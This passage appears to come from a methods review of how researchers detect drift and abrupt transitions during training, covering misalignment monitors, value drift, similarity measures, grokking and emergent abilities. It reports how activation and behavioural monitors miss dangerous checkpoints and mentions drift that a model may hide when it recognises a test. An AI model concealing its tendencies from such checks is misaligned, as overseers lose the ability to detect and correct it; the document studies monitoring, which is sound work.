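The test set contained 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, and 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five came from runs that later became dangerous, so they might equally be called early warnings. Because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole runs to calculate the confidence intervals, which were 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms.

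In a separate control experiment, they trained each model on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In two of the models, the harmless data caused 65% and 72% as much drift as the dangerous data. The monitor still raised false alarms at only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. A model's representations can therefore change a lot while its behaviour stays safe, but the direction of the change is informative.

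Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the monitor gave an alarm before the behavioural crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. This is roughly as expected, because Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. To give advance warning, a monitor could be trained to predict the rate 10 or 20 steps later.

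"The same checkpoint" means only that both crossings fell in the same 10-step interval. The timing of the behavioural crossing is also uncertain, because a measured rate of 6% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points even with 400 independent answers. If the rate rises slowly, it could appear to cross the cut-off one or two checkpoints too early or too late.

Nghiem and colleagues compare the timing of two crossings but don't test whether either series changed abruptly. Their results show how much the apparent speed of drift can depend on the training method. With adapters, the drift built up over roughly 60 steps, about half of a run. When they trained all the weights, it levelled off within the first 10 steps, by the first checkpoint after the start. This looks like a jump, but the checkpoints give only an upper limit on how long the change took. Their monitor, calibrated on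 adapters, also missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints in the full-weight runs.

### Matching changes in behaviour and representation

Researchers can show that an internal change accompanies misalignment only if they measure both at the same checkpoints of the same training run. They also need to compare equivalent points on the two curves. If they compare the onset of the internal change with the midpoint of the behavioural change, the internal signal will seem to give early warning even when both curves have exactly the same shape.

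Different noise levels can also make one measure falsely appear to change before another. Activations on a fixed set of prompts have no sampling error from generated answers, so a small change in them is easy to detect. A misalignment rate based on 400 answers may have to rise by 5 percentage points before the rise is detectable. If both changes start at step 100 and build up slowly, the change in activations will usually be detected first. Comparing the fitted midpoints of the two changes, with confidence intervals, is fairer than comparing the first checkpoint at which each is significant.

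A match in one run is weak evidence because it can easily happen by chance. If a behavioural change occurs at a random point in a 700-step phase that has an internal spike at step 200, the chance that the two fall within 125 steps of each other is about 36%, compared with 7% for 25 steps. The chance of a match is higher still if the internal series has several peaks, as the cosine series did.

Many runs with different seeds, datasets and learning rates would give a much better test. If the two changes are connected, the behaviour should change later in runs where the internal change comes later. Researchers can estimate how much agreement to expect by chance by pairing the time of the internal change in each run with the time of the behavioural change in another run under the same training conditions. The analysis should include runs in which only one change occurs, because they are direct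 evidence against a close connection.

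## Values and representations in post-training

The studies of emergent misalignment used deliberately harmful data, but the ordinary training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant also changes its answers and its activations. This post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' expressed opinions through both stages in *Value Drifts*.

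### Measuring a model's opinions

The trained models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 questions five times each. The questions covered 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and climate change, and called for a value judgment, for example on whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these probabilities gives three series per topic, whose values add up to 1 at each checkpoint.

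Two numbers summarise each series. Drift magnitude is the change in average probability from the start to the end of a training stage. Drift time is the share of the stage's steps that pass before the series comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

Supervised fine-tuning often changed the models' stances a lot, and the direction depended on the data. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.73 on abortion and 0.38 on immigration. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration barely changed (+0.01), while its probability of a supportive one rose by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, since 63% of the WildChat examples most similar to the test questions were neutral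 and 62% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

### A jump or a fast approach to a plateau

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as rapid. For Llama-3-3B on WildChat, 31 of the 33 drift times are 0.09, or one eleventh of the run. That point appears to be the first saved checkpoint, at step 500, after the model had trained on 64,000 conversations.

Each of these series therefore has one point before the move and the rest after it, so a jump and a smooth approach to the plateau would look the same. If the approach was exponential and 95% complete by step 500, going from 10% to 90% of the change took about 370 steps. That is more than nine times as long as the entire insecure-code runs in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

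To decide between the two, the researchers would need a checkpoint every 25 steps or so up to step 500. They could then compare a step and a sigmoid with an exponential approach to a limit:

y(t) = y∞ + (y₀ − y∞)·exp(−t/k)

Here y₀ is the starting level, y∞ is the plateau and k sets how long the approach takes. This curve changes fastest at step 0, whereas in a jump the series would stay flat for a while and then reach the plateau within one or two checkpoints. The learning rate rose for about the first 180 steps, which would slow the start of a smooth approach and make it look slightly more like an S-curve, so fitting the curves against the summed learning rate would also be worthwhile.

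Drift time can't replace this comparison, partly because it depends on how precisely the researchers measured the stance. If the stance approaches its final value exponentially with time constant k, changes by D in total, and has a confidence interval that extends δ on each side, the drift time is k·ln(D/δ) steps. For a change of 0.38, that is 1.3 times k if δ is 0.10 and 2.9 times k if δ is 0.02, so the less precise measurement makes the same run look more than twice as fast.

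### Smaller changes in preference optimisation

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback, a standard set of about 61,000 answer pairs. They compared three algorithms. PPO trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then rewards the language model for answers that score well. DPO skips the separate model and directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO. The table shows how the probability of a neutral answer changed in Llama-3-3B, first during fine-tuning on WildChat and then under each algorithm:

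| Topic | Fine-tuning | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The paper concludes that preference optimisation causes little or no drift. This fairly describes the results for abortion, but on climate change SimPO almost completely undid the shift towards neutrality.

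Most drift times in this stage were between 0.14 and 0.42, which Bhatia and colleagues interpret as early change. But a steady trend can also produce drift times in this range when the total change is small. For example, a steady fall of 0.12 over the whole run, with an interval of 0.08 on each side, has a drift time of 0.33.

The researchers suspected that the stances moved so little because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually express similar opinions. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. When the supportive answers were marked as better, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 0.53, compared with 0.02 on UltraFeedback. This is good evidence that the preference data affect how far stances move. The increase took about 400 of the 886 training steps, and checkpoints were 100 steps apart,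 so these series could at least give a rough estimate of the transition's width.

The comparison between algorithms is less convincing. On the same pairs, support rose by 0.15 with SimPO and didn't change with PPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to how the algorithms work, but DPO used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, 20 times that of the other two, which could explain much of the gap. PPO may also preserve opinions less well in models first trained on Alpaca. In the appendix, PPO raises opposition to immigration by 0.37 in two such models, although the appendix gives identical magnitudes for both, so at least one set must be wrong.

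### Building a representational drift series

Besides a model's opinions, researchers track its representations during post-training. They run the same prompts through every checkpoint and save the activations at one layer. With n prompts and d activation values per prompt, each checkpoint gives an n × d matrix. A similarity measure then gives a single number for how alike any two of these matrices are.

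The most widely used measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Let X and Y be the matrices from two checkpoints, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation or an overall change of scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Drift is 1 − CKA.

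CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the prompts differ most. Suppose all the variation between prompts lies along two independent directions, and the first has ten times the variance of the second. If training replaces the second with an unrelated pattern and leaves the first unchanged, CKA is 100/101, a drift of about 1%.

Procrustes distance treats the prompts as two clouds of points. It rotates one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the mismatch that remains.

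*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) measures drift with a stability measure called Shesha. In its basic form, Shesha describes a single model. It randomly splits the activation values into two halves, computes the distance between every pair of prompts in each half, and checks whether the pairs rank in the same order by distance in both halves. To measure drift, Raju instead correlates the ranks in one model with those in another and subtracts the result from 1.

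### Distance from the start and distance between neighbours

The same run can look very different depending on whether researchers compare each checkpoint with the starting model or with the previous checkpoint. Suppose a model's activations move in a straight line at constant speed v, and checkpoints are h steps apart. After j checkpoints, the distance from the start is v·h·j, which keeps rising, while the distance between neighbouring checkpoints is always v·h. Someone who saw only a plot of the first distance might think the model was becoming less and less stable, and someone who saw only the second might think nothing was happening.

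| Movement | Distance from the start | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, in one direction | Rises in a straight line | Flat |
| Fast at first, then slower | Rises and levels off | Starts high and falls |
| A single jump | Steps up | One spike |
| Steadily out and back | Rises and returns to zero | Flat |

The distance between neighbouring checkpoints measures how fast the change is happening, so it peaks where the change is fastest. Even a gradual S-curve has such a peak, so a peak alone doesn't show that the change was abrupt. If the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, each distance should be divided by the number of training steps it covers, or a wider gap will look like a burst of change.

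The contrast is even stronger with CKA, because 1 − CKA grows with the square of a small change. If a model moves steadily and has drifted 10% from its starting point after ten checkpoints, the drift between neighbouring checkpoints is only about 0.1%. A monitor that compares neighbours and raises an alarm at 5% would never go off.

### Which measure reacts first

Raju compared the three measures on 23 pairs of models, nearly all consisting of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The average drift was 25.1% with Shesha, 12.9% with CKA and about 15% with Procrustes. Raju concluded that Shesha detects nearly twice as much change as CKA, but the measures use different scales, so a larger percentage doesn't mean greater sensitivity.

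One of the pairs is Pythia-1B and a version pretrained separately on deduplicated text, so instruction tuning doesn't account for the difference between them. Their Shesha drift was 10.6%, almost the same as the 10.9% between Qwen2-0.5B and its instruction-tuned version.

None of the pairs can show whether a change was abrupt, because each gives only one distance between two finished models.

Raju added increasing amounts of random noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, which convert sentences into vectors, to find out which measure responds to the least noise. With an alarm threshold of 5%, Shesha responded at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 models and at the same level in the other seven. Procrustes responded at the lowest average noise level, 0.040, compared with 0.123 for Shesha and 0.136 for CKA.

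Procrustes also raised the most false alarms. In a separate test with small random changes to language models' weights, Raju counted an alarm as false if the model's accuracy had dropped by less than 1%. Procrustes raised a false alarm in 44% of these cases, compared with 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA. A figure in the paper gives slightly lower rates for Procrustes and Shesha. These alarms are false only as warnings of lost accuracy, because the activations had changed.

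Raju's explanation is that Procrustes adds up tiny changes across many minor directions. The shared 5% threshold probably also contributes. When the noise doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, the Procrustes score roughly doubled, from 7.6% to 15.4%, while the Shesha and CKA scores more than quadrupled, from 1.2% to 5.4% and from 0.9% to 3.9%. Scores that grow with the square of a change start out much smaller, so they cross 5% later.

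The comparison is fairer when each measure's threshold is set to produce the same false-alarm rate. At a rate of 5%, Shesha detected 90.2% of the harmful changes and Procrustes detected 85.4%. Across all possible thresholds, the three measures separated harmful changes from harmless ones almost equally well.

### The topology of activations during fine-tuning

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) measured representational drift during training in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion weights on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture of both. Three were base models, and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, was already instruction-tuned. They saved a checkpoint every 5 steps early in training and less often later.

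At each checkpoint, the activations for 750 prompts form a cloud of 750 points. Persistent homology describes the shape of this cloud by connecting all points closer together than some distance, gradually increasing that distance, and recording when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. Malhotra and colleagues compared these records between successive checkpoints and called the difference topological velocity.

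The velocity rose to a peak early in training and then fell. In the 1-billion-weight model Gemma-3-1B, it peaked near step 20 in every run, whatever the random seed or training data. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, the first third of training accounted for a larger share of the total movement than it did when the researchers shuffled the order of the checkpoints.

This is good evidence that the representations changed most at the beginning, but it doesn't show a jump. A smooth exponential approach to a plateau would also outscore the shuffled series, because shuffling only tests whether the order of the checkpoints matters. With checkpoints 5 steps apart, a rise and fall spread over several of them suggests a fast but continuous change. A learning-rate warm-up could produce the same pattern.

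The three kinds of training data were nearly indistinguishable during the early burst (p = 0.92), so the burst was probably a general response to fine-tuning. Simpler measures, such as how far the centre of the cloud moved, also detected it. These measures soon returned to baseline while the topological velocity stayed higher, which Malhotra and colleagues interpret as continuing reorganisation. Random fluctuations could contribute to the higher velocity, because distances can't be negative and so the fluctuations never cancel out.

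The three base models continued to refuse around 2–3% of harmful requests, although their representations changed. Phi-3-mini's refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the data. Topological velocity peaked at the same time as the change in next-word probabilities between successive checkpoints, or slightly earlier. This comparison is fair because both measure speed. A speed would appear to peak first if it were compared with a distance from the start.

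### Calibrating a drift detector

The false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold such as 5% is unknown until someone measures how much the score varies when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports this measurement for a behavioural score. The instrument has 30 questions about self-interest (whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needs) and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings. It also includes 35 harmful requests. A separate model classifies the answers, and drift is the difference in the share of aligned answers between the two models being compared.

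Kaplan reports a drift only when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, which should produce false alarms in about 5% of comparisons. The interval comes from resampling whole questions, because answers to different wordings of one question resemble each other. To check this rate, Kaplan had 40 model configurations answer everything twice. The true difference between the two sets is zero, so any interval that excludes zero is a false alarm. This happened in two of 40 comparisons for self-interest, one for oversight and none for harmful requests.

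This null test covers only the randomness in the answers. It does not cover differences between servers, which changed the same model's results by up to about 3 percentage points.

Kaplan also reports the smallest drift the instrument would detect 80% of the time, 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this threshold was about 3 points in Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering, and roughly 8 to 11 points in Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more. When the instrument detects no drift, Kaplan states how large an undetected drift could be.

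To test the instrument on real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers. The table shows Qwen's self-interest drift, in percentage points, relative to a copy trained only on correct answers:

| Harmful share | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

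With reasoning on, the instrument did not detect a large change in the model trained on 75% harmful answers. That model scored within about 3 points of the copy trained on correct answers, but with reasoning off it was 30 points less aligned. Kaplan also measured the activations with Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor, and the power-seeking reading had already made 71% of its full shift. However, the monitor wasn't specific to harm, because training on correct advice alone had moved this reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did.

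The instrument can also miss drift in tendencies that its questions don't cover, and drift that a model hides because it recognises a test.

### Detecting drift and judging its shape

The two rows of the table come from the same weights but suggest different shapes of drift. With reasoning on, there seems to be a threshold between 75% and 90% harmful data, whereas with reasoning off the drift grows fairly steadily. The apparent threshold therefore results from how the model answers, and partly from the scale, because almost all answers are aligned with reasoning on, which makes small differences hard to see.

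Each column is a separate fine-tuned model, so the table doesn't show how fast any of them changed during training. But the same effect could distort a metric series. If a model's tendencies drifted steadily, tests with reasoning on might show no change for most of the run and then a sudden rise.

A team could use Kaplan's instrument on a series of checkpoints by comparing each one with the starting model. The team would need a stricter threshold, because every added comparison is another chance of a false alarm. The threshold would limit only the risk of reporting drift when there is none. To limit the risk of calling a smooth change abrupt, the team would also need to run simulations from a smooth curve, with measurement noise taken from the null test.

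Judging the shape of the drift also takes more precision than detecting it. Llama's self-interest drift reached 31 points with fully harmful data, a change the instrument detects easily. The first tenth of that drift is 3 points, about the standard error of a single comparison, so the onset would be hard to distinguish from noise in the series. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

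## Grokking and the choice of metric

In Kaplan's experiment, the same models seemed to have a threshold when they reasoned before answering and to drift fairly steadily when they didn't. A single training run can also look abrupt by one measure and gradual by another. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises to new examples much later, apparently all at once. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small networks that learned arithmetic and similar tasks.

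### Late generalisation in modular addition

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network solves its task. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with one weight update per epoch. Training included weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights at every update.

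The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

The finished network adds by rotation. It converts each number a into the sine and cosine of the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the angles for a and b, and scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c))

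This score is highest at the right answer, where the angle is a whole number of turns. The network computes it for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. The five waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Good evidence supports this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from the network's activations, its loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (4.73).

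### Sudden in one metric, gradual in another

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the algorithm to define two progress measures, metrics that improve smoothly before a sudden change in performance and are causally linked to it. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in its output. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training data when they remove those frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to rely on rotation instead of memorised answers.

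| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The rotation algorithm therefore developed over about 8,000 epochs while test performance barely changed. During cleanup, weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the algorithm.

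Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual rather than sudden. The algorithm did form gradually, but some internal measures also changed quickly during cleanup. The sum of the squared weights fell more sharply than before, and the weights rapidly became concentrated on a few frequencies. Cleanup lasted 4,600 epochs, about 12% of the run, so the drop in test loss took at most that long.

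The two progress measures can also be computed only after training, because the five key frequencies come from the finished network, so nobody could have used the measures as a warning at epoch 5,000. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

### How a metric creates a jump

Suppose a model has to produce an answer of 20 tokens, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, exact match is p²⁰:

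| Accuracy per token | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

If accuracy per token rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 over 100 checkpoints, its transition width is 80 checkpoints. The width for exact match is only about 21 checkpoints, all near the end of the run, and would be about 2 with an answer of 200 tokens. A longer answer makes the jump in exact match sharper without any change in how the model learns.

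A changepoint method would probably find a real break in the exact-match series, but that break would not show that the model's ability to predict tokens had also changed suddenly.

Small test sets make the early part of the curve look even flatter. At a per-token accuracy of 0.70, the exact-match rate is about 0.0008, so a model tested on 400 answers would most likely get none exactly right. Its measured score could stay at zero while per-token accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.70.

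In practice, token errors aren't independent. If one mistake tends to lead to others, errors fall in fewer answers, so exact match is higher for the same accuracy per token and rises less steeply. If all 20 tokens are always right or wrong together, the two metrics are equal.

In modular addition, the answer is a single token, so this calculation doesn't apply. Accuracy still involves a cut-off, because a pair counts as correct only when the right answer's score is higher than all 112 others. This could make the rise in accuracy more abrupt, much as a judge's cut-off can make a change in the misalignment rate more abrupt. But the cut-off can't fully explain grokking, because the test loss has no cut-off and also drops suddenly.

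### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same issue is central to a debate about larger models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appear in large language models but can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. On tasks such as arithmetic, accuracy stayed low over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo challenged this interpretation in 2023. According to Hong and Hong's summary, they argued that many of these jumps come from metrics that apply a threshold or another non-linear rule to a probability that improves smoothly. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the results with continuous metrics, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some discontinuities might be genuine. They plotted results against model size, but the argument applies equally to training time.

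The thresholded outcome may still be the one that matters in practice. A bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong, and a program with one syntax error may not run at all. For someone who needs the whole answer to be right, a rise in exact match from 1% to 36% is a real and large change, even if per-token accuracy rose only from 80% to 95%.

These positions are compatible because they concern different quantities. A developer can use the continuous metric to forecast when the thresholded one will reach an important level. If accuracy per token is 0.90 and rises by 0.01 per checkpoint, exact match should reach about 36% in five checkpoints. The measurements must be precise, because an error of 0.01 in the final accuracy per token would change the prediction to 29% or 44%.

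### How an average hides jumps

Averaging can have the opposite effect and make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose a benchmark tests 50 equally weighted skills, and a model learns each one instantly, but at times spread evenly over the run. The average score then climbs in 50 steps of 2 percentage points each. With a standard error of 2 points per checkpoint, those steps would look like a steady rise.

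Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps beneath smooth loss curves. Separating the loss by example isn't always enough, because one example may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), therefore also separates the loss by direction of movement in the space of the model's weights:

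1. At regular intervals in training, find the directions along which the loss curves most sharply, and add them to a list of mutually perpendicular directions.
2. For each example and direction, multiply the slope of the example's loss by the distance the weights moved, then add a correction for curvature. This estimates how much the movement changed the loss on that example.
3. Add up these changes over time to get one curve per example and direction.
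4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They measured the loss on 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps. Clustering ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, such as hundreds and thousands, but did not identify the tokens that require carrying a 1. Those tokens made up 51% of the purest cluster of ordinary loss curves and 97% of the purest POLCA cluster.

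They then counted clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", one that starts on average after step 1,000, when the overall loss has levelled off. They found one in 35.5% of the POLCA clusters and in none of the clusters based on ordinary loss.

The method also found recognisable patterns in a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that Kangaslahti and colleagues kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as words that follow a comma. In some of these clusters, the curve changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

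This is good evidence that a total loss can conceal skills that models learn at different times. It is weaker evidence that the model learns them abruptly. To date a breakthrough, Kangaslahti and colleagues find the step t at which this quantity is largest:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the loss curve and Δ is 100 steps in the arithmetic experiment. The formula's value peaks somewhere on every curve, even a slow S-curve or pure noise, so it dates a change without testing whether the change was fast. As written, it also peaks at the end of a fall in loss instead of the start, because the slope increases most there. This could move some breakthroughs past the step-1,000 boundary.

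The 97% figure is also somewhat inflated, because it describes the best of many clusters. POLCA regroups the tokens for each direction, which gives it more chances to produce a pure cluster. A fairer test would count how often clusters this pure appear when the carry labels are shuffled.

Kangaslahti and colleagues have tried POLCA only on small models. It needs many closely spaced checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, so using it on a large model would probably require a less compute-intensive way to choose the directions.

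### Fit each run before averaging

Averaging over random seeds causes the same problem as averaging over skills. Suppose a metric follows an S-curve with a transition width of 10 steps in every run, but the midpoint varies between runs with a standard deviation of 50 steps. The average over many runs then has a transition width of about 130 steps, so a sigmoid fitted to it would make the change look about 13 times slower than it was in any single run.

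It is therefore better to fit each run separately, then report the typical width and how much the midpoints vary. If single runs are too noisy for this, a hierarchical model can fit them together while giving each its own midpoint and width.

A plain average can't make smooth runs look abrupt. At any step, the slope of the average is the mean of the individual slopes, so it can't be steeper than the steepest run. A sharp rise in the average is therefore evidence that at least some runs rose sharply at nearly the same time.

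### Synergy between neurons

Some researchers describe grokking as a phase transition in roughly the physicist's sense. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, base this claim on how neurons share information. They trained a simple network with 250 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 97, and repeated each experiment with five seeds.

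Their measure, O-information, separates redundancy from synergy. Neurons are redundant when they carry the same information, and synergistic when they carry information together that none of them carries alone. For n variables, it is

Ω = (n − 2)·H(all) + Σⱼ [H(variable j) − H(all except j)]

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Three copies of the same coin flip give Ω = 1 + 0 = 1, so redundancy dominates. Now take two separate coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables determine the third, but no single one reveals anything about another. The total entropy is 2 bits, so Ω = 2 + 3·(1 − 2) = −1, and synergy dominates.

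Clauw and colleagues sorted the neurons into 10 groups and searched every combination of groups for the most synergistic and the most redundant. With weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose early, fell, and rose again before the network generalised. With weight decay of 2, synergy had a single, larger peak, the delay before generalisation was shorter, and test accuracy rose more sharply. With weight decay of 10 or 50, the network never generalised and synergy was lower.

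An early peak in synergy might therefore predict grokking, but Clauw and colleagues say they would need more models and statistical tests to confirm this. They also trained the most synergistic neurons on their own, with all the others set to zero. With weight decay of 2, this smaller network generalised sooner than the original. But the remaining neurons didn't do much worse than the synergistic ones, so this is only weak evidence that synergy causes generalisation.

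None of these results shows that the change sharpens as the network grows, because all the networks had the same number of neurons. Clauw and colleagues leave larger networks to future work, so their evidence is much weaker than their title suggests.

Hong and Hong describe a theoretical model by Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel that gives the idea more support. In it, memorising and generalising correspond to the two valleys of a first-order transition. The model covers a simplified two-layer network, so it doesn't establish that other cases of grokking work the same way.

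### Several metrics from the same text

Hong and Hong base their own claim of a phase transition on several metrics that change together. They trained their 3.6-million-weight Shakespeare model for 600 epochs with each of five seeds and averaged all results over the seeds. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters and classified each word as correct if it appeared in the training text and incorrect otherwise.

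The number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. Hong and Hong also divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and compared these counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. Their main statistic is the index of dispersion, the variance of the counts divided by their mean. It is 1 for a Poisson distribution and lower if the counts are more regular.

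For correct words, the index started near 1 and ended below it. For incorrect words, it started below 1 and ended near 1. Hong and Hong interpret this reversal as a reorganisation of the model's language, but rising accuracy is a much simpler explanation. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window then has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q), so its index of dispersion is 1 − q. For incorrect words, the index is q. As q rises from near 0 to near 1, the two indices swap values, even if q rises at a constant rate.

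The indices also briefly reversed direction around epochs 230 to 250. A steady rise in the share of correct words wouldn't produce this reversal, but a temporary drop would be enough to explain it.

Hong and Hong argue that a metric artefact is unlikely because several independent metrics changed at about the same time. These metrics aren't independent evidence, because Hong and Hong computed them all from the same generated text and the same division into correct and incorrect words. Anything that alters the text, such as a change in the learning rate, can therefore change all the metrics at once. The metrics also depend on a threshold, since a word counts as correct only if all its characters are right.

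Their averages suggest that the five runs changed at similar times, since widely scattered changes would have blurred together. But the increase in correct vocabulary accelerated between epochs 250 and 400, a quarter of the run, so at least one of the changes wasn't especially abrupt.

### What independent evidence would look like

The most direct evidence for a phase transition would be a change that sharpens with model size. A team could train networks of four or five sizes with several seeds each, fit every run separately and compare the transition widths. Larger networks may also learn sooner, so it would be sensible to divide each width by the training step at the transition's midpoint. This ratio should keep shrinking as the networks grow if the change is a phase transition, and level off if it is a crossover. The metric, including the length of the answers it scores, has to stay the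 same because longer answers would also sharpen an exact-match curve.

Recurrence across seeds is easier to test. A change that recurs isn't an accident of one run, but it may still be gradual, and runs may change at the same time only because they share the same data and learning-rate schedule.

We can learn more about the cause of a transition from an intervention that moves it. Nanda and colleagues found that reducing weight decay delayed grokking considerably, and that grokking never happened without weight decay or other regularisation. With enough training data, the delay between learning the training pairs and generalising disappeared, but training and test loss both still fell sharply. The delay and the sharp fall may therefore have different causes.

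Moving a change in this way still doesn't make it a phase transition, because an intervention can shift a smooth change just as easily.

### Measuring change in the whole output distribution

One way to avoid choosing a task or a score is to compare everything a model might write. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from physics for this purpose. They give a model the same prompt at every checkpoint and compute how probable each generated text is. For each point in training, they average the output distribution over the L checkpoints before it and the L checkpoints after it, then measure the distance between the two averages. Their preferred distance is

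D = ½·Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of text x before and after. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time before some point and 20% of the time after it, and otherwise answers "no", D is 0.36.

Arnold and colleagues treat peaks in the distance D as possible transitions. They applied the method to Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, using short prompts and excerpts from web pages. With L = 6, D peaked at the start of training and again around step 80,000, close to when the weights of one layer changed rapidly. D peaked at different times for different prompts, so averaging over prompts could hide changes in particular kinds of behaviour.

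With L = 1, the average for the short prompts had clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Arnold and colleagues compared the checkpoints on either side of each peak and found that the output had changed at a single checkpoint, then returned almost to where it had been. They concluded that these peaks were outliers, not transitions between two lasting phases. A larger L reduces the effect of such outliers but blurs the timing. With L = 6, even an instantaneous change raises D for up to 6,000 steps on either side.

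A peak in D, like a peak in the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, doesn't show that the change was abrupt, and its cause may have little to do with learning. When Arnold and colleagues gave Pythia models a single number as a prompt, the output changed sharply between the numbers 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia's tokeniser represents numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 onwards as two.

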